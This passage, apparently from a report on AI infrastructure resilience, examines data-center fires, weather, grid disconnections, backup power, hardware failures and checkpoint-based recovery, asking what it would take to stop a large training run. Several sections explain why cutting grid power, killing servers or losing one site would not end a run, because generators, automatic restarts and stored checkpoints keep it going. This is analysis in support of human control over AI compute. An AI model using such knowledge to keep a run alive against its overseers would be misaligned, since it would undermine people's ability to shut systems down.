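An AI company is much less likely to lose a model this way. The weights of a two-trillion-parameter model would fill less than half a percent of the space G-Drive used. They are easy to copy to another site, and a company that has spent months on training has a strong reason to copy them. A similar fire at a training site could destroy chips and close part of the building for months, but the company could resume training from a copy of its checkpoint wherever it had enough chips.

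The auditors put the total damage at 351 billion won, almost six times the agency's estimate of 59.7 billion, partly because they included costs to society. The government is now separating batteries from server rooms. It also plans backup systems for 97 important services by 2028 and wants to be ready to close the Daejeon center in 2030 (한, *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*, 2026). On December 3, 2026, a government committee approved mandatory safety procedures for installing, replacing and moving major data center equipment (Telecompaper, *Korea tightens data centre safety requirements following battery fire*, 2026).

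Daejeon's layout was common among South Korean public institutions. According to the AI strategy committee, 69.5 percent of the facilities that ran the institutions' most important systems had no separate battery room in June 2025. AI companies may arrange their batteries differently. At Fairwater, the AI chips have no UPS, so there may be fewer batteries near the computers, though the site does have energy storage.

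### When the fire protection causes the outage

Fire protection can stop a data center even when nothing is burning. A gas fire-suppression system often shuts off the ventilation to keep the gas in the room, which also stops the cooling in an air-cooled hall. The noise from the gas nozzles can damage spinning hard disks. Sprinklers can damage electronics by spraying water on them.

The share of outages that operators blamed on fire suppression rose by six percentage points from 2024 to 2025. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the increase partly to accidental activation and partly to wider use of these systems. The 2025 figure is based on only 96 answers, so the increase amounts to about six data centers and could be partly due to chance.

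Some of these outages may be worth accepting. Donnellan and colleagues consider very sensitive smoke detectors combined with sprinklers the most effective protection against battery fires, although this may cause more precautionary shutdowns than some alternatives. A false alarm might cause a day of downtime, whereas the fire in Daejeon caused three months. An operator who cared only about downtime should then accept up to about ninety false alarms to prevent one such fire.

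### How much of a threat is the weather?

In the available records, weather directly causes few major outages. Donnellan and colleagues list ten of the worst outages of 2025, and none came directly from heat, drought or a storm. Four came from software or configuration errors, three from ransomware, two from fires and one from the cooling mistake at CME's data center. In their 2026 resilience survey, only 5 percent of 122 respondents named weather as one of the most common causes of their network outages.

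These numbers probably understate the effect of weather. The list covers only ten cases, and operators may record an outage caused by a storm as a generator failure, or one caused by a heatwave as a chiller failure.

Estimates of exposure are much higher. *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* (Hale, 2026) reports that more than half of the world's data center capacity is at risk from rising temperatures, heatwaves, drought and water stress. This figure describes where data centers are and what conditions they may face, not how many will fail.

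Suppose an exposed site has weather beyond its design limits once every twenty years, and its cooling fails in one of every five such events. Its chance of an outage from this cause is then 1 percent a year, far below the roughly 21 percent a year that the surveys imply for outages of any kind. Half of all data centers could therefore face a real hazard that causes only a small fraction of outages.

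The one-in-twenty figure is an assumption, and it could get worse. Engineers choose cooling equipment partly based on past temperatures, which become a poorer guide as the climate warms. Heat also affects a whole region at once, so it could reach several sites that an operator counted on as backups for each other. Only 55 percent of 310 operators in the 2026 resilience survey include climate in their risk assessments.

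In at least one case from 2026, a British hospital, the Queen Alexandra, declared a critical incident when the chillers at its data center failed during record heat, according to a headline listed in ServerNews' *Зона недоступности* (2026). A hospital's computer rooms may have little in common with a new AI campus, though. There is no public report of a heatwave stopping a large training site.

Drought is less likely to cause a sudden failure because operators usually have weeks to prepare. It mainly threatens sites that cool by evaporating water. Closed-loop sites like Fairwater need much less water, but they release their heat into the outside air, so a heatwave can still affect them.

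Storms mostly affect data centers through power lines and cables, but floodwater can also damage equipment directly. Generators, fuel pumps and switchgear are especially vulnerable in a basement, and drying or replacing them takes much longer than resetting a breaker.

Heatwaves will probably slow AI training more often than they stop it. If the chillers can remove only 80 percent of the usual heat, the operator can run the chips at lower power or turn some off. If training then runs at 80 percent of its normal speed, a week of such weather would delay the run by about a day and a half.

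## What happens when the power supply falters?

A data center that loses grid power usually keeps computing. On the morning of July 22, 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia that were using about 3,800 megawatts disconnected from the grid in about a minute and a half and switched to their own backup power. The event caused more trouble for the grid's operators, because power plants were suddenly producing far more electricity than customers were using. Backup equipment sometimes fails, though, and large training runs can damage a site's power equipment even when the grid is working normally.

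### The Virginia disconnection of July 2026

Bolts tightened to the wrong torque had apparently made a joint overheat on a 230-kilovolt line in Ashburn, Virginia. At 7:56 a.m. a wire pulled free and caused a short circuit. Breakers cut off the line within two or three cycles of alternating current, or at most 0.05 seconds. These preliminary findings by the utility Dominion Energy appear with those of the grid operator PJM in Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). Dominion planned to finish a formal analysis of the cause in September, but no final report appears to be public.

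The breakers then closed again automatically, as they often do after an animal causes a short circuit. But this fault was permanent, and the voltage dipped again each time they closed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line short-circuits. Breakers open, close again at once and reopen |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | The breakers at each end try again and reopen |
| 7:56:33 | Data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts leave the grid |
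| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | The last attempts fail, and the breakers stay open |
| 7:57:40 | Another 1,099 megawatts leaves |
| About 8:06 | PJM has the imbalance between generation and load back within limits |
| By about 8:26 | The data centers have returned to the grid |

Dominion's territory lost 3,869 of its 17,448 megawatts of load, or 22 percent. The two waves in the table add up to more, about 4,070 megawatts, perhaps because some data centers had returned to grid power before the second wave.

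*Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that a company with sensors in homes recorded the disturbance from Washington to Chicago. The company's customers in Northern Virginia noticed flickering lights and odd noises from refrigerators and air conditioners. The grid had no significant reliability problems, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. The disturbance was still the largest event of its kind that PJM had seen, about two and a half times the size of those in July 2024 and February 2025.

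### Why the data centers left

A short circuit draws an enormous current, which lowers the voltage across the surrounding area. To protect computers against these dips, data center designers normally follow an industry council's curve that shows which voltages computing equipment can tolerate and for how long, according to ESIG, a power industry research group. The curve allows a complete loss of voltage for only 20 milliseconds. A deep dip can last longer than that even when the breakers work perfectly, so the UPS has to supply the power.

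This needn't cause much trouble for the grid, because an ordinary battery UPS powers the computers through the dip and returns them to grid power once the voltage recovers. The *Incident Review* from NERC, the North American grid reliability body, explains that the trouble comes from systems that don't return them. NERC investigated a similar event in Virginia on July 10, 2024, when a failed lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from voltage surges, caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. About 1,500 megawatts of load left the grid, all of it from data centers, even though the utility's equipment hadn't disconnected any of them.

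Some data centers had a rotary UPS, which supplies power from a heavy spinning wheel while a diesel engine starts. Staff typically have to reconnect such a system to the grid by hand. But most of the lasting loss of demand came from a different feature, which counts voltage dips. After too many in a short time, typically three in a minute, the data center switches to its backup supply and stays there until someone reconnects it. NERC (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out." In 2024, about 1,260 megawatts of demand switched to backup on the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours.

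Switching to backup power after repeated dips is reasonable for a single building, because the dips may be a sign that the grid is about to fail and each one uses some of the batteries' charge. It causes problems when many buildings near the same power line have similar settings, because they all disconnect from the grid at once.

PJM has said only that the 2026 disconnection was "likely due to voltage ride-through performance," meaning the data centers' ability to stay connected during a disturbance. The timing would fit the counting feature, since the first wave disconnected a few seconds after the fourth dip. Their return within half an hour fits less well. PJM attributes the second wave to high voltage caused by the first, but two more dips came just before the second wave and may have contributed.

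Engineers also disagree about what was wrong with the settings. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, thinks data centers are too sensitive to voltage and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the 2024 equipment wasn't too sensitive. Savalia says that utilities and data centers each designed sensible protection but didn't coordinate it, and that companies then copied the same designs from campus to campus, which made the campuses disconnect together.

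Savalia's explanation fits the 2024 data better. Most of the lasting loss came after the first dip, not during it as one would expect if the equipment simply couldn't tolerate low voltage. Bernabeu could still be right about other sites or about the 2026 event, for which the settings aren't public.

### Why frequency and voltage rise

In a power plant, steam, gas or water turns a heavy rotor, while the electricity that customers draw slows it down. When these two effects balance, the rotor turns at a steady speed. This speed sets the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America.

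When a large load disappears, the plants go on producing the old amount of power for a moment. The surplus speeds up the rotors, and the frequency rises at a rate of

frequency × surplus power ÷ (2 × energy stored in the rotors).

The 2 is there because a rotor's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so spinning it 1 percent faster takes about 2 percent more energy.

Virginia belongs to a grid that covers most of eastern North America. Suppose power plants with a capacity of 400,000 megawatts are running on it, and their rotors store as much energy as the plants produce in four seconds, or 1.6 million megajoules. If 3,800 megawatts of load vanishes all at once, the frequency initially rises by

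60 × 3,800 ÷ (2 × 1,600,000) ≈ 0.07 hertz per second.

Without correction, the grid's frequency would pass 61.2 hertz in about 17 seconds. PJM wants data centers to be able to run continuously up to that frequency. On a grid one-tenth the size, the same loss of load would push the frequency past that level in less than two seconds.

Automatic controls at the power plants respond within seconds by letting less steam, gas or water into the turbines. In July 2026 the frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, compared with 60.047 in 2024. PJM's operators then ordered plants to produce less. Meanwhile, much of the surplus flowed to neighboring regions, with PJM's exports rising from 2,119 to 5,304 megawatts in half a minute.

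Voltage rises for a different reason. Power lines lose voltage when they carry a heavy current, so utilities connect capacitors to raise it. When the current suddenly falls, the capacitors raise the voltage too much. In Virginia, automatic controls and operators disconnected capacitors and switched on reactors, which are large coils that lower the voltage. Nearby power plants also helped.

A bigger event could escalate. High voltage causes more data centers to disconnect from the grid, which raises the voltage further. Power plants also disconnect to protect themselves if the voltage or frequency rises too far, and if too many do so, the power surplus becomes a shortage. ESIG lists cascading outages and a system-wide blackout as possible results. Neither Virginia event came close to that, but PJM already serves about 10,000 megawatts of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 more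 by 2030, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026).

### The rules PJM proposed

On November 16, 2026, PJM asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission grid, to approve ride-through rules for computing sites of 50 megawatts or more. PJM wants the rules to take effect on January 16, 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would have at least a year to comply.

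The table shows the voltage limits in PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), which dates from September. The final filing may differ in its details.

| Grid voltage, as a share of normal | How long a site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | It may disconnect at once |
| 110–120% | 1 second |
| 90–110% | Indefinitely |
| 80–90% | 2 seconds |
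| 50–80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

All six dips in 2024 were below 50 percent and lasted less than a third as long as the quarter second in the last row. These rules would have required the data centers to stay connected.

A site could still use its batteries during a deep dip. In a shallower dip, with voltage between 50 and 90 percent of normal, it could reduce its power draw only in proportion to the voltage. In either case, it would have to return to at least 90 percent of its earlier load within two seconds of the voltage recovering. An ordinary battery UPS can probably do this with suitable settings, but a rotary UPS that staff have to switch back by hand can't.

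The draft also prohibits sites from disconnecting merely because they have counted a certain number of dips. A site whose equipment needs such a counter must be able to stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. That matches the six attempts to energize the faulty line in 2026, which took about 80 seconds.

PJM believes the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had followed them. That seems plausible, but compliance may be slow. According to Savalia, some sites need only new settings, while others need design changes that take several years. PJM says in its draft that it is considering extensions.

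Texas has had similar rules since August 2026, but they exempt many sites that were already running or had signed connection agreements by November 2025 (Egan and Choi, *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, 2026). NERC also sent FERC a proposal in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). PJM expects NERC's minimum ride-through standards to follow in 2027.

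### Cutting a site off from the grid

The Virginia event suggests that a utility could not quickly stop a data center by disconnecting it. Savalia writes that such an event is "a clean success" from inside the building, because the batteries take over, the generators get a start signal and the computing continues. If a utility opened the breakers to one of these sites, the generators would probably start, and the computers could run until the fuel ran out. Someone would also have to stop the backup supply or the computers themselves.

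Fairwater, near Atlanta, is an exception because its AI chips have no such backup. Most data centers in Northern Virginia serve cloud customers, so their good performance in July isn't evidence that an AI training site would survive the same dips.

A sudden cut also affects everyone else on the grid, especially when the load is large or the grid is small. The largest campus, New Carlisle, probably draws less than 1,500 megawatts even with cooling included, and PJM lost that much load in 2024 without serious trouble. The eastern grid could probably absorb the sudden loss of any single AI campus running today, although the voltage nearby might need correcting. Cutting off ten such campuses at once, or one large campus on a small grid, would be much more dangerous.

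Advance notice makes a large reduction in demand much safer. If a gigawatt site powers down evenly over ten minutes, operators have to reduce generation by only 100 megawatts a minute. On July 2, 2026, during a heatwave, PJM warned large customers that it might require them to be ready to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes, according to ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organization. PJM didn't need to use the measure.

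The proposed ride-through rules probably wouldn't interfere with a deliberate shutdown, because they cover automatic responses to grid disturbances. PJM also plans to develop limits in early 2027 on how quickly large computing sites may change their load. If those limits apply to reductions, they should have an exception for safety emergencies, with a procedure for warning the grid operator.

### When the backup equipment fails

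UPS systems, transfer switches and generators, the most common sources of power-related outages, fail in different ways.

A UPS usually sits between the grid and the computers all the time, so a fault in it can cut their power even when the grid is working. Its batteries can also deteriorate unnoticed. They may look healthy for months, then fail within seconds of taking the full load. Because the cells in a battery are connected in series, one failed cell can stop the current from the whole string.

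On March 29, 2025, a Google data center zone in Columbus, Ohio, lost utility power. The UPS batteries, which should have kept the computers running until generators took over, also failed, and virtual machines there shut down immediately. According to Google Cloud's incident report, engineers bypassed the UPS and restored power from generators almost two hours later. The disruption lasted six hours and ten minutes.

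A transfer switch can stick or misread the state of the grid, which may leave the site connected to a dead utility line while its generators run with nothing to power. Generators can fail to start because of a flat starter battery, contaminated fuel or, as in London, a missing start signal. They can also start and then shut down from overheating or overload.

These parts all have to work in sequence. If the batteries, transfer switch and generators each work 99 times out of 100, and their failures are independent, the whole sequence works about 97 times out of 100. Spare equipment improves the odds, but when many sites switch over at once, a few will probably still lose power. At 97 percent each, one or two sites out of fifty would fail on average. Some computers may therefore have stopped in Virginia in July, although PJM and Dominion don't mention any.

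Regular tests can find many of these faults. But a realistic test puts the full load on the backup supply, which risks causing the outage it is meant to prevent. This gives operators a reason to run easier tests, which can miss a battery that fails only under full load.

### How training strains the power supply

In synchronous training, all the chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results. Calculating uses much more power, so the whole cluster's demand rises and falls. At an ordinary cloud site, the power demands of thousands of unrelated jobs tend to even out.

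In *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), a power-company founder says that half the load of a gigawatt site can disappear and return every few seconds. Another executive says that AI sites sometimes draw 50 percent more than their design capacity for a split second. Both run companies that make equipment for such sites, so these may be extreme cases.

Malik interviewed more than three dozen people in the industry, and almost all said the physical strain was evident. Several had heard of cranks breaking off in small gas engines at data centers. One person said that gas turbines had developed cracks at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and that the site then used batteries to smooth the load. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, didn't respond to Malik's request for comment.

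When the electrical load jumps, the generator becomes much harder to turn, which twists the shaft connecting it to the engine or turbine. When the load drops, the shaft untwists. Enough of these cycles can crack the metal, even if no single one is strong enough to break it. The damage can be worse if the swings match the shaft's natural vibration frequency. The swings can also travel through the grid and damage equipment elsewhere.

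Batteries can absorb the swings, but they wear out too. Suppose a site's demand switches between 500 and 1,000 megawatts every two seconds. To keep the grid supply steady at 750 megawatts, the batteries have to provide 250 megawatts for two seconds and then absorb the same amount. The energy moved each way is only about 140 kilowatt-hours, roughly what two electric cars hold, but the batteries have to repeat this cycle 21,600 times a day at very high power. Some sites have had to replace batteries within months or even weeks, according to the Uptime Institute and others who work with operators.

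Software can also keep demand steady by having the chips do calculations that aren't part of the training while they wait for results, but this wastes electricity. Some sites use capacitors or flywheels instead, or add them to batteries. Several of Malik's interviewees said companies in a hurry to build had installed too little of this equipment.

Someone involved in financing data centers told Malik that some were available only about 80 percent of the time, which amounts to about 73 days of downtime a year. One anonymous estimate isn't enough to conclude that AI sites in general are this unreliable.

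Suddenly halting a large training run causes a drop in power demand much like those that occur during normal operation. If the site has enough batteries or dummy calculations to smooth those drops, it could also use them to reduce its load gradually after a halt.

### A blackout across a whole region

On April 28, 2025, the power grid failed across mainland Spain and Portugal shortly after 12:30 p.m. Spanish time. High voltage had caused power plants to disconnect, which raised the voltage further and caused more to disconnect. This feedback resembled the one in Virginia, except that power plants disconnected rather than electricity users. Operators had restored the Portuguese transmission grid by about midnight and the Spanish one by about 4 a.m.

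Large data centers generally kept running on generators, but many of their users couldn't reach them because homes, offices and eventually many mobile-phone masts had no power. There is no well-documented case of a large data center running out of fuel that day.

Spain's grid took about fifteen and a half hours to restore, and a site with the 12 hours of fuel shown in Flexential's chart could have run out before then. But many places got power back earlier, and generators burn less fuel when a site isn't running at full load. Operators could also order more fuel.

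Refueling would be much harder at a large AI campus with diesel backup for its full load. Diesel generators burn roughly 270 liters per megawatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site needs about 27,000 liters an hour, or nearly one large tanker truck. A gigawatt site would need about nine trucks an hour during a blackout, when hospitals and telephone companies also need diesel.

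## Why do training runs survive constant hardware failures?

Training runs survive hardware failures because operators regularly save the run's progress and software can replace a broken server within minutes. A run on about 32,000 chips at Meta stopped about nine times a day but still spent 95 to 97 percent of its time training. Bigger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart, so some companies now let the healthy part of a cluster continue while the broken part recovers.

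### How often the hardware fails

The most detailed recent figures come from the paper that Salpekar and colleagues published in February 2026. The 32,000-chip run used GPUs (graphics processing units), the most common type of AI chip. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. With eight GPUs to a server, the run needed about 4,000 servers, so it had about 9.2 interruptions a day, or one every 2.6 hours.

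Individual servers are fairly reliable. At this rate, the average server interrupts training once every 14 months. But in synchronous training one broken server stops all 4,000, so the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of parts. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with network links. Even if each link lasts five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour. Five years is about 43,800 hours, which divided by 100,000 is 26 minutes.

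The table compares the causes of unexpected interruptions in the recent run with those in an older log from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That log covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs.

| Cause | Llama 3 (419 interruptions) | Recent run (678 interruptions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the server's internal data connection (PCIe) | Not listed | 122 (18%) |
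| Faulty GPU computation | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Wrong results, including silent ones | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Cooling system | Not listed | 2 (0.3%) |

The recent rate is about 40 percent lower than that of Llama 3's training run, which had 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. Faulty GPU computation used to be the main cause. Salpekar and colleagues attribute its decline to fixing specific faults and quickly removing suspect GPUs.

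Nearly all of these faults are inside the servers or in the network between them. The logs are too short to show much about rare events, though, so cooling and power failures at the building could still be important. At 9.2 interruptions a day, 678 interruptions take about 74 days, so the two logs together cover roughly 128 days. A site with a 21 percent chance of an outage each year, the rough figure from the operator surveys, has only about an 8 percent chance of one in that time.

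New types of chips can be much less reliable. Microsoft's *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of early-stage AI chips where large jobs ran for a median of 2.67 hours before failing. That is about the same as the average for Meta's run, but Microsoft's jobs used around 1,440 chips, while Meta's used 32,000. Recovery initially took an average of 2.5 hours, so a job could spend almost as long recovering as training. Microsoft cut this to under ten minutes by testing servers before each job and automating the search for faults.

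### What a restart involves

After a failure, software first has to find the broken server. This is hard because thousands of healthy GPUs stop too. Meta's tool maps which GPUs are waiting for which and follows the chain to its end. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time.

The job then needs a replacement server. Getting one is quick if the operator has reserved spares, but requesting the whole cluster again can take up to five minutes. Every GPU must also reconnect to the others, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The software then loads the checkpoint. The next training step can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and prepare the training data again.

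Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training run on 100,000 GPUs can lose up to 10 minutes to each failure. They also estimate one failure every 18 minutes, so losing the full 10 minutes each time would leave 8 minutes of training in every 18, or an effective training time of 44 percent.

The paper's figure of one failure every 18 minutes is hard to reconcile with its own data. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, the 12,500 servers in a 100,000-GPU cluster would have about 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes. A failure every 18 minutes means 80 a day, almost three times as many. The paper attributes the figure to "estimates from our studies" in one place and to "production data" in another, and doesn't explain why each server would fail so much more often.

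One possible source is an earlier projection of 0.23 hours between failures for a job on 131,072 GPUs, cited in *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026). That scales to 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, though the match could be a coincidence. *From Detection to Recovery*, by the infrastructure company Lablup (2026), cites a different estimate of about 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 failure rate would give the same result.

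With a failure every 50 minutes and a 10-minute restart, ordinary synchronous training would be productive 80 percent of the time rather than 44 percent. That would still waste a fifth of a very expensive cluster's time.

### How training continues without the failed part

Meta's remedy is to divide the cluster into replicas, groups of GPUs that each hold a complete copy of the model. The replicas add their gradients together after each step. The full-scale test used 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, or about 98,000 GPUs in all, in four buildings.

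Suppose a GPU fails during step 100. Recovery then works as follows:

1. The failed GPU's replica stops, and the other 11 wait for its gradients. After 60 seconds, three times the length of a normal step, the software drops the failed replica and reconnects the rest.
2. Each healthy replica checks whether all its GPUs already have the complete gradients for step 100. If they do, it updates its weights and goes on. If not, it repeats the step.
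3. The 11 replicas continue training, each at its normal speed. Meanwhile, the failed replica gets a spare server and restarts, which involves only 8,192 GPUs instead of the whole cluster.
4. By the time the failed replica is ready, the others may be starting step 120. While they compute that step, it copies the weights from the end of step 119 directly from a healthy replica.
5. At the end of step 120, the healthy replicas contribute their gradients to the sum as usual, and the returning replica contributes zero. All 12 apply the same sum to the same weights, so they are identical again and start step 121 together.

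In systems that keep several copies of the same data, a copy that has fallen behind normally has to repeat all the work it missed while the others move further ahead. A training replica can avoid this because the weights after a step depend only on the earlier state and the sum of the gradients. Adding zero doesn't change the sum, so the replica can contribute zero and finish the step with the right weights without computing any gradients itself.

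Salpekar and colleagues ran the full-scale test only once because it tied up so many GPUs. When they shut down one replica, the whole cluster stalled for about three minutes. Half of this delay was avoidable, since software that prevents abrupt changes in power demand added 45 seconds and a bug added another 45. The cluster stalled again for about 100 seconds when the replica returned, bringing the total to more than four and a half minutes.

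Meta has since found a solution for the power software and fixed the bug, which should reduce the total to about three minutes. Assuming that a full repair still takes 10 minutes, the cluster would then stall for 3 minutes, run on 11 of its 12 replicas for 7, and run at full strength for the remaining 8. Its effective training time would be

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80 percent.

The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, but that must be a typo, since 11/18 would give 68 percent. The 80 percent is a calculation, and Meta had not repeated the full-scale test with the fixes when the paper came out. With the stalls from the actual test, the same formula gives about 72 percent. If failures came every 50 minutes instead of every 18, the improved system would reach about 93 percent.

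Frequent failures could also make the model worse, since a step with 11 replicas uses less data than one with 12. To test this, Salpekar and colleagues trained small models on 256 GPUs and repeatedly removed up to three replicas at once, in some cases for 4,000 steps. The models' progress fluctuated more in the short term, but by the end they did about as well as a model trained without failures. Applying this result to the model in the full-scale test is quite an extrapolation, because the small models had three billion active parameters and that model had several trillion. The full-scale test itself was too short to show whether failures made the model worse.

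Google has used a similar method in production. When some of the chips training Gemini 2.5 failed, the run continued on the others, and each interruption delayed it by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, according to the company's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google spread the run across several data centers. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) puts the run's "goodput", roughly its effective training time, at 93 percent. This is better evidence than Meta's test because it comes from training a model that Google released.

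### How often to save a checkpoint

If all the replicas stop at once, for example because the whole site loses power, the run has to go back to its last stored checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints reduce lost work, but training may have to pause for each one.

Let *C* be the length of this pause, *M* the average time between failures that force the run back to a checkpoint, and *T* the time between checkpoints. The pauses take up a share *C*/*T* of the time. A failure happens on average halfway between two checkpoints, so repeating lost work takes up a share of about *T*/(2*M*). The total is

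*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*),

which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Solving for *T* gives the Young–Daly rule, named after John Young and John Daly:

*T* = √(2 × *C* × *M*).

If saving takes 30 seconds and a failure happens every 18 minutes (1,080 seconds), *T* is about 255 seconds, or a little over four minutes. A sudden stop then loses about two minutes of work on average and at most *T*.

Even at this best interval, pauses and repeated work take up about 24 percent of the time. Meta's figure of 44 percent for ordinary synchronous training does not include this lost time, so the true figure would be lower if each save paused training for 30 seconds.

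Shortening the pause for each checkpoint greatly reduces the lost time. A system can pause only to copy the weights into the servers' ordinary memory, then write them to storage while training continues. If this reduces the pause to one second, the rule gives a checkpoint every 46 seconds and a total loss of about 4 percent of training time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) goes further and tests saving after every step.

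When Google trained its first Gemini models, it kept spare copies of the model's state in memory, so that after a failure chips could recover from an intact copy instead of reading a checkpoint from storage. According to *Gemini* (2023), this raised the share of time the largest job spent on useful training from 85 to 97 percent.

Runs with replicas can store checkpoints less often. Meta's system stores one every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, because a failed replica normally copies its weights from a healthy one. If all four buildings lost power at once, the run would lose about 17 minutes of work on average. By the Young–Daly rule, this interval would be optimal for a run that takes 30 seconds to save a checkpoint and has to restart completely about every 18 hours.

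An operator who plans a shutdown can save a checkpoint just before it and lose almost nothing.

### Faults that don't stop the run

Some faults are harder to handle because they don't stop training. In silent data corruption, a defective chip produces a wrong number without an error message. That number can enter the summed gradient, which every replica then applies to its weights.

Salpekar and colleagues describe a case where 32 neighboring parameters, out of two trillion, suddenly jumped by more than ten million. They traced the error to one server from the parameters' position in the model. The recent run's 37 interruptions from wrong results came from just seven servers, but finding the cause took from several hours to several days. The count includes calculations that visibly failed to produce a number, so not all of these errors were silent.

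Other companies find such faults about as often. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* presents a detection system called AEGIS, which found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours of training. At that rate, a run on 32,000 GPUs would have one every two and a half days, compared with about one every two days in Meta's data. Llama 3's training run had six in 54 days on half as many GPUs, which is roughly half the rate AEGIS found. None of these counts includes corruption that nobody noticed.

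Training pushes chips to their limits, which can expose defects that factory tests missed, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). The usual way to find a defective chip is to run the same calculation twice, or on two machines, and compare the results. This works only if the software gives exactly the same answer every time, so Meta turns off some speed optimizations for these tests.

Repeating every calculation would double the cost of training, so companies check only some of them. Google's Ironwood chip repeats a random sample of its calculations on a different part of the chip that would otherwise be idle. Jouppi and colleagues report that this has found defective chips that every other test missed. AEGIS checks for corruption during training and slows the run by only 0.86 percent.

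Silent corruption also makes the latest checkpoint less trustworthy. If a chip has been faulty since Monday and the operator notices on Wednesday, all of Tuesday's checkpoints may contain its errors. The operator then has to restart from an older checkpoint and repeat the work. Google had to do this on large runs before Gemini 2.5, when finding the faulty machine could take many hours. Operators therefore have reason to keep a series of old checkpoints, and anyone who wanted to prevent a run from resuming would have to account for all of them.

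Other faults only slow the run. For example, a network link running at a fraction of its normal speed can hold up every GPU in the run. Slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to research cited by Ferrero and colleagues. Their own system measures the speed of each connection during training and sends data around the slow ones. It made training up to five times as fast in simulations of such faults, but the physical prototype had only eight GPUs.

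Heat has a similar but much weaker effect. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the GPUs lowered their clock speeds in the midday heat.

### Restarting on the same hardware

Many failures crash only the software and leave the hardware usable. Kim and colleagues cite data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In a study of a 256-GPU system, the share was 73 percent.

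The Leto system is designed to resume training after the training program crashes, without loading a checkpoint or repeating completed steps. It keeps the weights in a part of the GPU's memory that survives the crash, along with extra data that can reconstruct small damaged sections. A second copy of the program waits on the same server with most of its preparation already done. After a crash, it takes over the existing weights and continues training.

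On clusters of up to 72 GPUs, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best systems that rely on checkpoints. In a simulation with 131,072 GPUs and a crash every ten minutes, training was productive more than 95 percent of the time, but nobody has reported a test near that size.

Leto wouldn't help after a power cut, because the memory that holds the weights loses its contents. Meta's replicas would also lose their weights if all of them lost power together. If only one building lost power and the 12 replicas were spread evenly, with three in each building, the other nine could in principle continue at three quarters of the usual speed. Meta's full-scale test removed only one replica, so losing three at once remains untested at that size.

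### What it takes to end a run

Restarts don't always work. Lablup's report covers a 504-GPU cluster used to train Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. When a job failed, the software tried to restart it about every 11 minutes, but these retries succeeded in only 4 of 12 cases. Manual recovery succeeded 12.5 percent of the time, perhaps because people handled the harder faults. Typical downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours without.

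These delays are expensive, but even a long outage of a whole site has little effect on a run that lasts months. Google needed about 15 hours to restore every service after the Dutch cooling failure. A 100-day training run that lost that much time and had to repeat another half hour of work would finish less than 1 percent late.

Mistakes in the design of a run can waste far more training time than any hardware fault in these records. *SIGMA* describes a case in which part of the model started from unsuitable values. The team lost 15 days of training and needed 14 days to find the cause.

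An accident can therefore easily interrupt a run, but to end the run for good it would have to destroy every usable checkpoint, or so much hardware that the owner gave up. There is no public report of a large run that ended because a power cut or cooling failure destroyed its progress. However, companies rarely write about the runs they abandon, so the published records may make runs look sturdier than they are.

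The software that keeps runs going through hardware failures could also hinder a deliberate shutdown. During the 54 days of the Llama 3 log, people had to do significant manual work only three times, and automation handled the other interruptions. If someone tried to stop such a run by cutting power to a few servers, the software would probably treat it as another hardware failure and restart the job on spares. To keep the run stopped, someone would also have to turn off the automatic restart.

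## What are the physical ways to switch a cluster off, and how fast are they?

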